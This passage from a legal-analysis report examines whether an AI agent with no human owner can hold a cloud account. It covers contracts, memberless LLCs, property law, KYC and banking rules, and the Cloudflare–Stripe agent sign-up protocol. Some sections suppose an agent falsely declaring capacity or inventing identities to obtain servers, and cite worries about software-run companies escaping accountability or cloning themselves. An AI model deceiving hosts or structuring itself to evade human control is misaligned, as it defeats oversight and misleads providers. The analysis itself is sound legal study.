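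If the court took this view, the programmer would be the account's customer and owe its fees, perhaps without knowing the account existed. The agent would still have no owner in practice. The argument becomes much weaker if the programmer only published code that a stranger ran, or if another AI agent created this one without instructions. At some point, any human's connection to the sign-up is too weak for it to count as that person's act.

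A third possibility is that AWS has no contract but can claim the value of the services that the agent used. Many legal systems allow such claims to stop people from keeping benefits they had no right to, and Informaten's terms refer to the German version. AWS would need a defendant who received the benefit, but the agent cannot be sued, and a programmer who left long ago gained nothing from the server. If the agent has paid every bill, only the latest month's use would be unpaid.

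Binding the programmer seems right when a living person sent the agent out to do business, because that person created the risk and AWS had no way to know about it. If no such person exists, it is hard to see how there could be a contract. AWS would keep what it had been paid, and the agent would stay on the server only as long as AWS let it.

### When the account holder dies or is dissolved

In the orphaned case, the contract was valid at the start. The founder was an adult, or the company existed, so the declaration about capacity was true when made. Under AWS's terms, the agreement remains in effect until one side terminates it, and the terms don't list death or dissolution among the events that end it automatically.

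When someone dies, their contracts generally pass to their estate (the property and debts they leave behind), unless a contract depended on them personally, as a commission to paint a portrait does. The details vary between countries, but renting a server is hardly personal in that way. The uniform act counts an estate as a person, so an estate can be a party to electronic transactions. The agent could then be the estate's tool, as it was once the founder's, and the estate would owe the fees even if no heir knew about the translation service.

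AWS's ban on transfers complicates this. It applies when a customer assigns or transfers the agreement, and a customer's death would not normally count as either. On that reading, the estate takes over without AWS's consent. But the same clause makes the agreement binding on the parties' "permitted successors and assigns", and AWS could argue that an heir it never approved isn't a permitted successor.

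The estate probably inherits the contract and its debts, but an heir who wants to keep the account permanently probably needs AWS's agreement. That question may never arise in the orphaned case, because no heir is asking to keep the account. AWS's procedure for customers who have died is separate from what the contract allows.

AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the services. Google's cloud terms work in much the same way, and most important changes take effect 30 days after Google posts them. If the founder died in May 2026, nobody alive accepted AWS's June version. But the agent kept using the server, and a court could attribute that use to the estate, since attribution doesn't require anyone to know what the software is doing. If the court didn't, AWS would have to rely on the version the founder accepted.

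AWS has a clearer power to act if the account holder was a company, even when the agent behaves well and pays on time. It may suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or become the subject of a bankruptcy, liquidation, dissolution or similar proceeding. It must give notice, but the suspension can start immediately. AWS can then terminate the contract immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or after 30 days of suspension if it has not been fixed.

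The clause applies less clearly to an individual who has died, because its examples are events that happen to businesses, and the translation business is still operating as usual. AWS could reply that the test concerns the customer rather than the software, and that a dead customer has ceased to operate. That argument is reasonable, but it might fail. Google's October 2025 terms list late payment, policy breaches and security risks among the grounds for suspension, but not death or dissolution.

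Even where AWS clearly has the power to suspend a dissolved company, its agreement provides only that it "may" do so. A company could be removed from the official register while its agent kept translating and paying, and nothing in the agreement would stop the server until AWS found out and decided to act.

### When the agent has to make a false declaration

The self-registered agent has no earlier contract to rely on. To open an AWS account, it must accept an agreement in which the customer declares that they can lawfully make contracts. If the agent declares this about itself, the declaration is false. If it claims to act for a company, that claim is also false, because no company authorized it. Using its programmer's name without permission would be impersonation.

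The declaration about capacity could still be true. If a court treats the agent as its programmer's tool, the programmer is the customer, and an adult programmer can make contracts. But the court would have to attribute the account to a person even though the agent meant to open it for nobody, and an invented name would still be false.

If the agent told AWS that it has no owner, it could not truthfully complete the ordinary sign-up. AWS could still choose to host it, since contract law does not stop a company from knowingly letting a program run on its machines. AWS could end this special arrangement whenever it liked, but by hosting the agent it might become the organisation that answers for it.

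A false declaration may also break a conduct rule, because AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids using its services for fraudulent activity. Fraud usually means knowingly deceiving somebody to gain something or cause a loss. AWS relies on the declaration, and the agent gains a server. Knowledge is harder to prove, because the law treats software as having no mind of its own, so a court would have to look for a human who knew the declaration was false. That would be easy if a programmer had built the agent to invent identities, but if the agent had started doing so by itself, there might be nobody whose knowledge counted.

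The policy's wording also leaves room for doubt, because the agent lies to obtain the server but then uses it for honest translation. AWS's customer agreement separately mentions fraudulent accounts, which AWS may bill more often, so there is some basis for distinguishing a fraudulent account from fraudulent use. An agent that invented a person with a name and home address would be much closer to fraud than one that merely accepted the standard terms.

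AWS may suspend an account without settling this question if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could be fraudulent", a much lower standard than proving fraud. An invented identity would probably meet it. The declaration about capacity alone is a weaker basis for alleging fraud, but the agent still has no valid claim to the account unless there is legally a person behind the agent.

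### Does it matter if the bill is paid?

One objection to requiring a person or company behind the account is that AWS loses nothing by selling computing to an agent that pays the advertised price. AWS also accepts many human customers who could never afford to honour an indemnity. Since a student with no savings can open an account, it might seem arbitrary to refuse an agent with a steady income and a good payment record.

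This is a strong argument against making anybody pay damages, since AWS would struggle to show a financial loss. It is a weaker argument that the agent is entitled to stay, because AWS can suspend service for a material breach or possible fraud whether or not it has lost money. The argument may still help show that a breach isn't material, particularly in the orphaned case, where the original declaration was true and the estate may be a valid customer.

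The comparison with the student also leaves out much of what AWS gets from having a customer. A student with no money can answer questions about a suspicious file, and a court can order them to take it down. AWS can check their name against a sanctions list. If they lie about where they live and cause AWS to collect the wrong tax, AWS can pursue them. Google requires customers to pay any taxes, penalties or fines that result from their false declarations, but if the customer doesn't exist, Google may have to bear those costs even though the agent paid every invoice.

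## Can a company without human members, or the law of property, supply an owner?

A company can hold a cloud account, and American law may allow a company to exist with no people in it. The translation agent could then have a valid account with no human behind it. Property law can also assign the software to an owner who may not know it exists. Either way, the agent would have a legal owner but might have nobody in charge of it.

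### How a company can lose its last member

The most promising form is the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how to run it. Ordinary corporations are less suitable because, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains, their managers must be humans, while other kinds of firm may have a legal person, such as another company, as their manager.

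Shawn Bayern (2014), an American law professor, suggested that an LLC with no members would suit software that runs itself. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property rights in it.
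4. The founder leaves the company, which now has no members.

The company would own the translation agent, hold the AWS account and receive the customers' fees. The company, not the software, would be the legal person. Its operating agreement would give legal effect to the software's decisions, much as a contract can tie somebody's pay to a formula that a computer calculates.

The fourth step is controversial because most LLC statutes require a company with no members to dissolve. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the basis for the law in more than twenty states, this happens after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. Bayern concludes that the founder can extend or remove the 90-day limit.

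New York's wording supports Bayern's argument better. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) quotes the statute as allowing 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Nevada has a similar rule, in the text that FindLaw lists as current on 1 January 2025. Virginia's statute had no default time limit when Bayern wrote.

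### Would a court accept it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. According to Bayern's summary, the argument relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" and uses personal pronouns for managers. Scherer also expects courts to reject as absurd any reading that leaves software in charge.

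Bayern replies that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time with no members. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies in New York have managed other companies for decades. The uniform act also lets founders register an LLC before it has any members and hold it unused until they need it.

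These replies show that an LLC can lack members temporarily, but not that it can do so permanently. The grace periods are best read as time to find a new member, and a court could hold that "such other period" must eventually end. Specifying a very long period in the operating agreement, such as 500 years, would probably not make the arrangement more persuasive to a judge who disliked it.

A founder can avoid this dispute by setting up two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company then has a member, but not a human one. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's reading of the statutes "questionable" but accepts that the two-company version works. The company-held case therefore doesn't depend on whether an LLC can have no members.

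Bayern's other fallback keeps human members who own the company on paper but can't do anything about the software. For example, the company could have 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements. Fagan, who reads the uniform act much as Bayern does, still considers it uncertain whether a company with no members is lawful after the 90 days. State registries are unlikely to settle the matter. Under the uniform act, founders file only basic details, such as the company's name and address, and keep the operating agreement private, so a state could have registered such a company without knowing it.

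Bayern also doubts that a challenge would serve much purpose. He imagines a robot's LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. Nobody has cheated them, and it would be odd to give the seller back the house along with the profit. This is a good argument against undoing past sales, but it gives the translation agent less protection against its host, because AWS can end the contract without a court first dissolving the company.

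If the company is dissolved, the agent could still lose its account and server while the company legally exists. Bayern points out that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that it can still sue and collect debts owed to it. But AWS's customer agreement lists dissolution proceedings among its grounds for suspension.

### The danger of companies that software controls

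LoPucki's main objection is that Bayern's method would work, and is therefore dangerous. He calls a legal entity with no human controllers an algorithmic entity, and expects such entities to do best in crime, where it is an advantage that they cannot be imprisoned. A company also gives the software an identity, because customers, banks and landlords deal with a registered name and may never learn that no human is making the decisions.

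LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this by regulation. A founder can register a company in one state or country and do business in another, and governments that earn money from registrations compete for them by requiring less of companies. More recently, two researchers have raised a similar worry, that an AI-run company could escape accountability by cloning itself (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

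Bayern answers that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve an algorithmic company, and that people already abuse ordinary LLCs without anyone calling the statutes absurd. He would deal with each harm directly instead of requiring a human member. His approach is reasonable for a translation service, which does only what a human-run competitor does. It is less reassuring if the software starts to misbehave, since a fine takes only the company's money and there is no manager to disqualify or arrest.

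### Special laws, human contacts and ownership reporting

Reyes's *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) describes how several states have partly accommodated companies that run on code. Many of these laws concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that use programs on a blockchain to hold money and make decisions. In Wyoming, an LLC can become a DAO by stating in its founding documents that it is one. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that has explored whether an AI could serve as the managing member of such an LLC. Wyoming's separate 2024 act for nonprofit associations would not suit the translation agent well, because it requires at least 100 members.

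Wyoming and Utah, which also has a DAO act, both require a company to have a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. (The term has nothing to do with AI agents.) Founders usually pay an annual fee to a firm that does this for many companies. The firm gives a court somewhere to send a lawsuit, but it does not direct the software or pay the software's debts. It forwards the papers to whatever address the company gave, which here would be the translation agent's own inbox.

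Delaware is considering a more ambitious plan, the Artificial Intelligence Company, which would let an AI agent's entity sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*. But Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, reports that the plan still requires one human. It was still a proposal on 19 November, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The plan has also met opposition in Washington. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents.

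By contrast, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). A law that only denies legal personhood to software does not block Bayern's method, which relies on the company being a legal person.

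Bills introduced in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri Senate would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a legal entity, and by barring AI systems from owning or controlling property. An operating agreement that hands every decision to software would probably count as such an appointment, even if it never used the word "manager". A founder could still try registering the company in another state, since American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal arrangements.

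Federal reporting rules no longer require American companies to identify a human owner. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. A company with no human controller would have had nobody to name. In March 2025, however, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. An American LLC that holds the translation agent therefore does not have to file this report, although a cloud host may make its own checks. This largely restores the position LoPucki criticised in 2018, when most states registered companies for a fee without asking who owned or controlled them.

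### How property law could assign an owner

Even if nobody sets up a company, somebody may own the agent. Fagan thinks ownership should depend on whether anyone can trace the software to its creator.

For traceable software, Fagan relies on accession, the rule that gives the owner of one thing whatever is closely enough connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, whose AI tool looks for gaps between existing patents. Without telling anyone, the tool sets up its own business and sells medical software based on what it has found. Although the tool did most of the work, it wouldn't exist without Parent, so Fagan would give the business to Parent. He also argues that developers will invest less in such tools if they can't keep what the tools produce.

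On this view, the translation agent has an owner in most versions of the example. In the orphaned case, the founder owned the software, and the estate inherits it. In the self-registered case, the agent belongs to whoever created it, if the creator can be identified. In the company-held case, the founder transferred the agent to the LLC, so accession isn't needed to supply an owner.

Accession is harder to apply when someone builds the agent from parts that other people have published. The developer of an open-weight model is connected to every agent that runs on it, but has usually permitted others to use the model. The person who assembled and launched the translation service has a better claim, because they chose the business and supplied the money.

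Fagan argues that if untraceable software sits on a machine that only one firm uses, that firm should own it, because the software probably came from inside the firm. If it sits on a public cloud, he prefers first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever catches it. The owner would be the first party to gain decrypted access to the software and take control of it.

Under the rule, a cloud provider such as Amazon would have to compete with everyone else to capture an untraceable agent. Fagan argues that Amazon does nothing to attract such an agent beyond selling its usual service, and has no more incentive than anyone else to improve the agent. In practice, Amazon would have a large advantage because it controls the machines, whereas an outsider who broke into the account would probably violate anti-hacking law. Fagan says legislators could remove that obstacle. Encryption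 would reduce Amazon's advantage, and its promises to customers about their data might limit what it could do.

These are proposals about how courts and legislators should adapt old rules. Fagan notes that nobody has yet gone to court over software that another program created without instructions. Software also differs from a captured animal because another copy may be running elsewhere. Whoever takes over the translation agent's server gets the copy on that server and its customer records, but the earnings may be in a cryptocurrency wallet that needs a separate key.

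Fagan wants somebody to own even a harmless agent, partly because of tax. An agent that nobody can trace may pay no tax, which lets it undercut human translators and agents whose owners do pay. He suggests that governments or charities subsidise attempts to capture such an agent if capturing it would cost more than it is worth.

A bounty is suited to harmful software. Fagan's examples include automated hacking, phishing and market manipulation by an AI that hides among normal traffic. A government or charity would offer a reward to the first person to capture or eliminate the AI. The bounty makes sense if stopping the harm is worth more than the reward and the cost of running the scheme. A provider that can easily quarantine the software is a better candidate for responsibility than one that cannot find it. This reasoning would not justify a bounty on an honest translation service, but the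 service could become a target if it began committing fraud.

### Would a provider want to own its customer?

On the figures assumed for the translation service, the agent has about $60 a month left after paying its server bill to AWS, its host. If AWS became the owner, it would gain the $60 and any savings the agent had, but it would be paying for the server itself.

In return for $60 a month, AWS would have to file the business's tax returns, protect its customers' data and deal with complaints. If the agent mistranslated a contract, the injured customer could sue AWS, which has a great deal of money, and AWS would have no account holder to cover its losses. A missing heir might also demand the business back, and one letter from a lawyer could use up several months of profit.

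AWS would be more tempted to take over a much more profitable agent, but heirs or creators would also be more likely to make rival claims. Its other customers might not like to see their host take over a business because the owner had stopped replying. For an ordinary small account, it is easier for AWS to keep collecting the fees or switch the server off.

### Does the company satisfy the contract?

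If the LLC is valid, it can probably meet the account-holder requirements. It is a legal entity that can make contracts, so it can truthfully accept both AWS's and Google's terms. The founder could open the account on the company's behalf before leaving. If the agent opened it later, it would be acting for a legal person, unlike the self-registered agent. Two LLCs that own each other might be an exception to Xu's assumption that every shell company has humans behind it.

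The company has to pay its state fees and keep its registered agent, or the state may dissolve it. It also has to respond to lawsuits, or it would lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend it. An agent that can answer customers' complaints could probably handle the paperwork, but a missed notice could undo the arrangement.

Whether the agent is still ownerless depends on what the owner is needed for. A customer with a claim for a bad translation can sue the company and collect from its bank account if there is enough in it. The company also owes AWS for its bill. For those purposes, the company is as good an owner as many small businesses that have a human founder but no savings.

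But if AWS asks why the server has started sending unusual traffic, only the agent can reply for the company. The two LLCs own each other. The company is a legal owner, but it isn't a functioning organisation apart from the software it owns, and no human can change the agent's instructions or decide to shut the business down. In that sense the agent is still ownerless, even though its account may be valid.

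## Do know-your-customer rules make cloud providers identify a human?

American law does not generally require cloud providers to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required this for foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized it. India and China do require hosts to identify the people and companies that rent servers. Most countries place similar duties on banks and payment companies, so an ownerless agent is more likely to face a compulsory identity check when it tries to hold or move money than when it rents a server.

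### The rule that the Commerce Department proposed

The proposal, published on 29 January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined draft regulations for two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules making American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the duty to foreign resellers of American IaaS and called for reports when foreign customers train large AI models.

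The government's reason is that foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data, spy and attack infrastructure, then move to new servers before investigators catch up. A reseller may keep no record of who they are, so a legal demand for the customer's name can fail. The rule was meant to ensure that such a record exists, whatever the customer does with the server.

The draft covers any American person or company that sells IaaS, including American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. It defines IaaS as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", and it includes free trials. There is some argument about what else the definition covers, but a plain rented server like the translation agent's is the most obvious example.

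Each provider would write its own customer identification program, with procedures for finding out who its customers are. The provider would collect at least a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account, and the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because, after public comments, it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

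The provider would then have to verify foreign customers, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who each one was. It would also have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed, and certify to the government every year that it had updated its program. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in the law firm summary *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, put the maximum civil fine at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

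The provision on beneficial owners comes closest to requiring a human. When a company or other organisation holds the account, the provider would have to identify every individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. An individual means a natural person, so another company or a program would not qualify. The Bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

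A provider would not always have to turn away a customer it could not identify. Under the draft regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, providers would have to write procedures for such cases. These should cover when to refuse an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, and when to close it "or subject it to other measures, such as additional monitoring". A provider could therefore keep a small, well-behaved account open and monitor it, even after failing to verify the customer.

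### What the proposal would have meant for the translation agent

An agent that registers itself doesn't fit the draft's definitions. A customer is an "individual or entity" that contracts with the provider, and an entity is a partnership, trust, corporation or other organisation. Software is none of these, nor is it a foreign or American person, and the draft has no third category. In practice, the provider would ask for a name, fail to match it to anybody, and use its procedures for customers it cannot verify. If a court treated the agent's programmer as the real customer, the provider would have to identify the programmer.

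The orphaned case would depend on the founder's nationality and residence. If the founder was an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or somebody located in the United States, the provider would only have had to confirm that. A founder abroad would have gone through verification when opening the account, and would have passed because the details were true at the time. The draft also requires periodic checks on existing customers, which could reveal that no one was behind the account any more. But providers would set these checks according to risk, and would probably not give high priority to a small server that sends out translations and whose bills are paid.

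The rule would not apply to an account if the customer "and all beneficial owners are U.S. persons". An LLC organised under American law counts as a US person wherever its managers are, and if no individual owns or controls it, it has no beneficial owners. Read literally, the exemption would cover such a company because it has no foreign beneficial owner, even though the rule was supposed to identify the people behind companies.

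The drafters can hardly have wanted that. The draft also requires "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of any customer who claims to be American, and a provider could treat an empty list of owners as an unanswered question. A foreign company without human owners would have a harder time, since it would have to name its beneficial owners before it could get an account. The draft doesn't specify what happens if a company has none.

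### Why a duty about foreigners means asking everyone

A provider must know which customers are foreign before it can verify only those customers. The Bureau partly accepts this in its explanation of the rule, which says that programs must set minimum data requirements for all prospective customers but limits verification to foreign ones. The draft regulation is slightly narrower. It lists the minimum data for foreign customers and lets providers decide what they need from everyone else, provided they have a "sound basis" for telling the two groups apart.

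The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registrars, argued that this limit would mean little in practice. Any customer could be foreign, even one who gives an address in Ohio. A provider facing fines and possible criminal charges would want to be sure, which would require verifying every customer. The Coalition complained that people would in effect need a licence to use the internet.

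The Coalition has a point about incentives. A wrong guess about an Ohio address could cost a provider much more than an unnecessary check. For an ownerless agent, this matters more than the formal scope of the rule. An American founder or LLC might be exempt on paper and still have to produce a human's documents, because the provider would need them to establish the exemption.

### Would it have caught anybody?

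The Coalition also said that the government had no evidence the rule would work. Three years after the first order, nobody had reliable data on which attacks hackers carried out with which kinds of server, or on how much an identification program would reduce the harm. The Coalition quoted a 2023 report from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The committee's members come from industry, so its view is not independent of the companies that would have paid for the checks.

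Cost was the other main complaint. The Bureau estimated that each review would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a review. The comparison is rather unfair, since a bank has to investigate a new client far more thoroughly than a host checking a name and address, but $39 is still a lot for a customer who rents a server for $5 a month.

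Other commenters were less hostile to the aim. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported keeping foreign hackers off American servers but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identification requirement an important step despite its limitations.

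Critics object that criminals will lie to get through an identity check. If they are right, the rule would exclude the harmless translation service more reliably than the people it was meant to stop, because an honest agent would say it has no owner and fail the check. The government could answer that it wants an owner's name on file in case a harmless service turns harmful, and an agent with no owner cannot supply one.

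### What became of the proposal

The executive order behind half of the proposal has been revoked. A presidential notice of 24 March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) continues the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under it, so the basis for verifying foreign customers survives. The same notice records that an order of 20 January 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training.

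Commerce shows little sign of finishing the rest. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published on 14 August, covers work planned through 31 October 2026. The accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists the Bureau's three most important rules for the year, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

The identity rule is also missing from the pending, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the rule's absence is weak evidence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the previous year's list included a proposal on cloud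 computing products, but that proposal belongs to a separate programme on technology supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries.

The proposal is probably dormant, neither final nor formally withdrawn. An American host may still choose to check its customers' identities to prevent fraud.

### India, China and the European Union

India's rule is broader than the American proposal. In April 2022 CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents, directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to register validated names, addresses and contact numbers for their customers. Providers must also record each customer's reason for hiring the service and "ownership pattern", and keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions make no exception for Indian customers, so providers don't have to work out which customers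 are foreign.

A self-registered agent has no true name to give an Indian host. An orphaned agent is in a better position because the host would have validated its founder's details at the start. A company could give its registered name but would have trouble describing its ownership pattern if it had no human members.

China comes closest to requiring a person in charge. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide network access, domain registration and certain other services to obtain users' real identities, and to refuse service to those who withhold them. A website on a mainland Chinese server also needs a filing with the authorities naming a person responsible for it. The translation agent sells through a website, so to host it there, the agent would need a human name for the filing even if the host asked for nothing more.

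The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires domain registries and registrars to collect and verify contact details for the people and organisations that register domain names. The Digital Services Act, also of 2022, requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell through them. Neither law contains a general duty to identify somebody who rents a server. The American proposal, by contrast, covered servers and exempted domain registration.

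The European rules would apply to the translation agent when it registered a domain name, and again if it sold through a marketplace instead of its own site. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also requires online businesses to publish their name and address. That duty falls on the business, so an agent could be breaking the law in Europe even if its host had fully complied.

### Banks and payment companies

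The agent has to collect its customers' fees and pay for its server, and compulsory identity checks are most common in payments. Since 2003, American banks have had to obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number from an individual who opens an account. The rule defines customers as persons, a term that covers humans, organisations and anything else the law recognises as a legal personality. Software that opens an account on nobody's behalf is outside that definition, so the bank could not accept it as a customer.

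Under the customer due diligence rule that the Treasury adopted in 2016, a bank must identify each individual who owns at least 25% of a company, and also one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The second requirement applies even if nobody owns 25%. The Commerce proposal also covered individuals with substantial control, whatever they owned, but it did not require every company to name one, so a company without people could fall outside it. A bank applying the 2016 rule would need a person's name, which the company in the company-held case could not provide.

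The Treasury's 2025 exemption for American companies covered only the reports they file on their own ownership, so banks still had to ask who was in charge.

Anti-money-laundering law requires card issuers to identify the people they issue credit cards to, and American cryptocurrency exchanges to verify their customers. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 extended such duties to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. A host that accepts a card therefore has some indirect assurance that another company identified somebody when the card was issued, but it can't tell from this whether that person is still alive.

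*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security problems in commerce between AI agents, finds that financial identity rules assume a human account holder. If an agent controls a wallet and makes its own payments, the customer could be whoever deployed it, the company that made the model, or the developer of the software around it. The survey warns that criminals could exploit this uncertainty by passing money through chains of agents until nobody can tell whose it is.

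Under this solution, the deployer would prove their identity when launching the agent, and the agent's digital credentials would be tied to that person. The operator of the financial infrastructure would monitor transactions. The agent would count as an automated process with no regulatory status of its own. This fits current law, since no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

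This would work for most agents, but it identifies the deployer only once. The records would lead to a dead person in the orphaned case and, in the self-registered case, to whoever launched the agent, if anybody did. AWS would also probably not count as the infrastructure operator, because Mao and colleagues take the idea from international guidance on businesses that transfer crypto-assets for others, and a company that rents out a server doesn't do that.

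### Rules aimed at large training runs

Some proposals for identity checks on computing power cover only the most powerful AI systems, and the translation agent is far below that level. The Commerce proposal would have required a report when a foreign customer's transaction could lead to training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. It left the technical threshold to be set later. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which are the individual calculations performed during training.

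Suppose the agent's server has one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the best that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do in a common format. If it ran at full speed all year, it would perform:

10^15 operations per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.15 × 10^22 operations

At that rate, it would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. The real figure would be much lower. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it processes. With 30 billion parameters and ten million tokens a day, the agent would use:

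2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 × 365 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 operations a year

It would then need more than 450,000 years. Translating text with a finished model is not training, so even this comparison overstates how close the agent would come to the threshold. The draft defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, so the agent would be training if it adjusted its model using its own corrected translations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 100 million tokens of corrections would require 1.8 × 10^19 operations, less than a five-millionth of the threshold.

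Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the Bureau to delay these reporting rules until allies adopted similar ones, but to go ahead with customer identification, which is the part that matters for an ownerless agent.

Congress has considered reviving that part in a bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (House of Representatives, 2026). A draft dated 11 January would require Commerce to make IaaS providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing power they use, and to issue the regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law. This main duty is wider than the bill's title, which refers to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres.

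Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar presented an AI cloud security bill on 26 June, according to Axios' *Gottheimer and Moolenaar roll out AI cloud security bill* (2026). Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* that their legislation will have cloud companies protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users". Taken literally, that would include American users, but a sponsor's summary is not a reliable guide to whom the bill covers.

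A third bill has gone further through Congress but would do less to make providers identify their customers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It would let the Bureau apply export controls to the use of restricted technology through the cloud, so a provider might need a licence before letting certain foreign customers use an advanced chip. The provider would have to know enough about those customers to tell whether it needed the licence. It would not have that reason to ask about a customer running a translation service on an unrestricted chip.

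## How far can an AI agent open and pay for an account by itself?

An AI agent can now open an account with a mainstream host, choose a plan and start paying. A person has to do little more than sign in once at the start, but that person becomes the host's customer. The schemes that large companies launched in 2026 let agents act on someone's behalf, so an agent with no one to represent can't use them long-term.

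### How the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol works

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol for agents that need hosting. To put an application online, a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay, and an access token, which a program presents instead of a password (Cloudflare, 2026). Before the launch, humans usually handled all three.

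The user first installs Stripe's command-line tool, signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent can then take over:

1. It requests a catalogue of services and picks one that suits what the user asked for. The user doesn't need to know which hosts exist.
2. Stripe vouches for the user's identity to the host. If Cloudflare has no account under the user's email address, it creates one. If it already has one, the user must approve the agent's access to it.
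3. Cloudflare sends back an access token, which Stripe's tool stores and the agent uses to put the application online.
4. For a paid service, Stripe also sends a payment token, with which the host can bill the user. The agent never sees the card number. If the user has no card or other payment method on file, the agent asks for one.
5. Stripe limits what the agent can spend to $100 a month with any one provider, unless the user changes the limit.

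Stripe applies the default limit of $100 a month to each provider separately, so an agent using three providers can spend $300 a month. The catalogue listed more than 60 providers in November 2026, so the theoretical maximum was about $6,000 a month. It included several smaller hosts but not AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The translation agent's assumed bill of $810 would exceed the default limit for a single host, so somebody would have to raise it.

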